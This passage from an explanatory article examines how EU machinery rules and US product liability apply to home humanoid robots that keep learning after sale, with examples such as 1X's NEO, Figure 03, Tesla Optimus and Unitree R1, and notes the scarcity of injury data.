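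The regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the word covers a neural network that the manufacturer trained before sale and then froze. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions. A learned model that decides when a child is too close probably falls under this rule. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to protect the child with a separate, fixed limiter and let the robot learn only its preferred speed, since that design probably falls outside the rule.

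A change after sale counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it affects safety enough to require certain new protective measures. A robot's learning is therefore not a substantial modification if the manufacturer planned it, even if it continues for years. Household appliances are exempt from the regulation to the extent that the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules cover them. A robot vacuum cleaner seems to be an appliance, but a humanoid that cooks, carries things and helps people out of bed is harder to classify.

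The start date creates another gap. If a company lawfully places a robot on the market in December 2026 under the old directive, shops may keep selling it, and it may still be learning in 2030. Authorities can order a recall if they find that the robot poses a risk, but they may not find this out until it has injured people.

In the United States, the lawyer on Mondaq sees no coherent regulatory framework for home humanoids, so much will depend on lawsuits. An injured person can blame the design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning. If the robot has changed since it left the factory, a court must first decide what counts as its design, and for that it would need the logs and the exact version of the model that was running. The European logs would not automatically help, because the regulation allows their use only to show an authority that the machine complies. Insurance may also have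 gaps. The lawyer notes that a manufacturer's liability policy probably wasn't written for a product that changes its behaviour after sale.

### Home robots in late 2026

Rachman and colleagues describe humanoid home robots as prototypes that may someday tidy a home, whereas the lawyer writes that many are consumer products already in use. Both can be true of a machine that people can buy but that still needs a lot of help.

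The clearest example is NEO, from 1X Technologies, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month. According to the lawyer, it does about 60 to 70% of its work by itself. For the rest, a person in California wearing a virtual reality headset takes over and can see into the buyer's home. This operator is similar to the mentor in the theory of asking for help, but sees only what the robot's cameras show, so neither the robot nor the operator can see a child behind the sofa.

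Another company, Figure AI, put its Figure 03 into homes for early testing in late 2025. The robot has foam padding on its limbs and touch sensors that detect forces as small as three grams. The lawyer writes that it "learns in real time", which could mean that the robot adjusts its own policy in the living room, or that it sends recordings to the company, which trains a new version and installs it later. If the robot adjusts its own policy, a household could have one that nobody else has tested. If the company trains the new version, engineers can check it, but a mistake may reach every home at once. Buyers should know which method their robot uses.

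Tesla has described its work with the Optimus humanoid as mainly learning and data collection, and planned to place robots outside its own factories by late 2026. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a smaller humanoid, the R1, for $4,900. At that price, many buyers will have no engineer to supervise a trial.

Rachman and colleagues cite shipments of about 2,500 humanoid robots in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. They also quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life within five to ten years.

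There is still little data on injuries. The kick that Ulanoff describes shows that a humanoid can hit a child without anyone intending it, but it isn't evidence about learning, and one video can't establish an accident rate. In July 2026, the lawyer was still describing the first lawsuit over a serious home-robot injury as a future event.

Better figures may take time. The European regulation requires member states to report accidents and serious close calls involving the kinds of machine on its list and other machines they are concerned about. The first reports were due in July 2025, and the next are due in July 2030.
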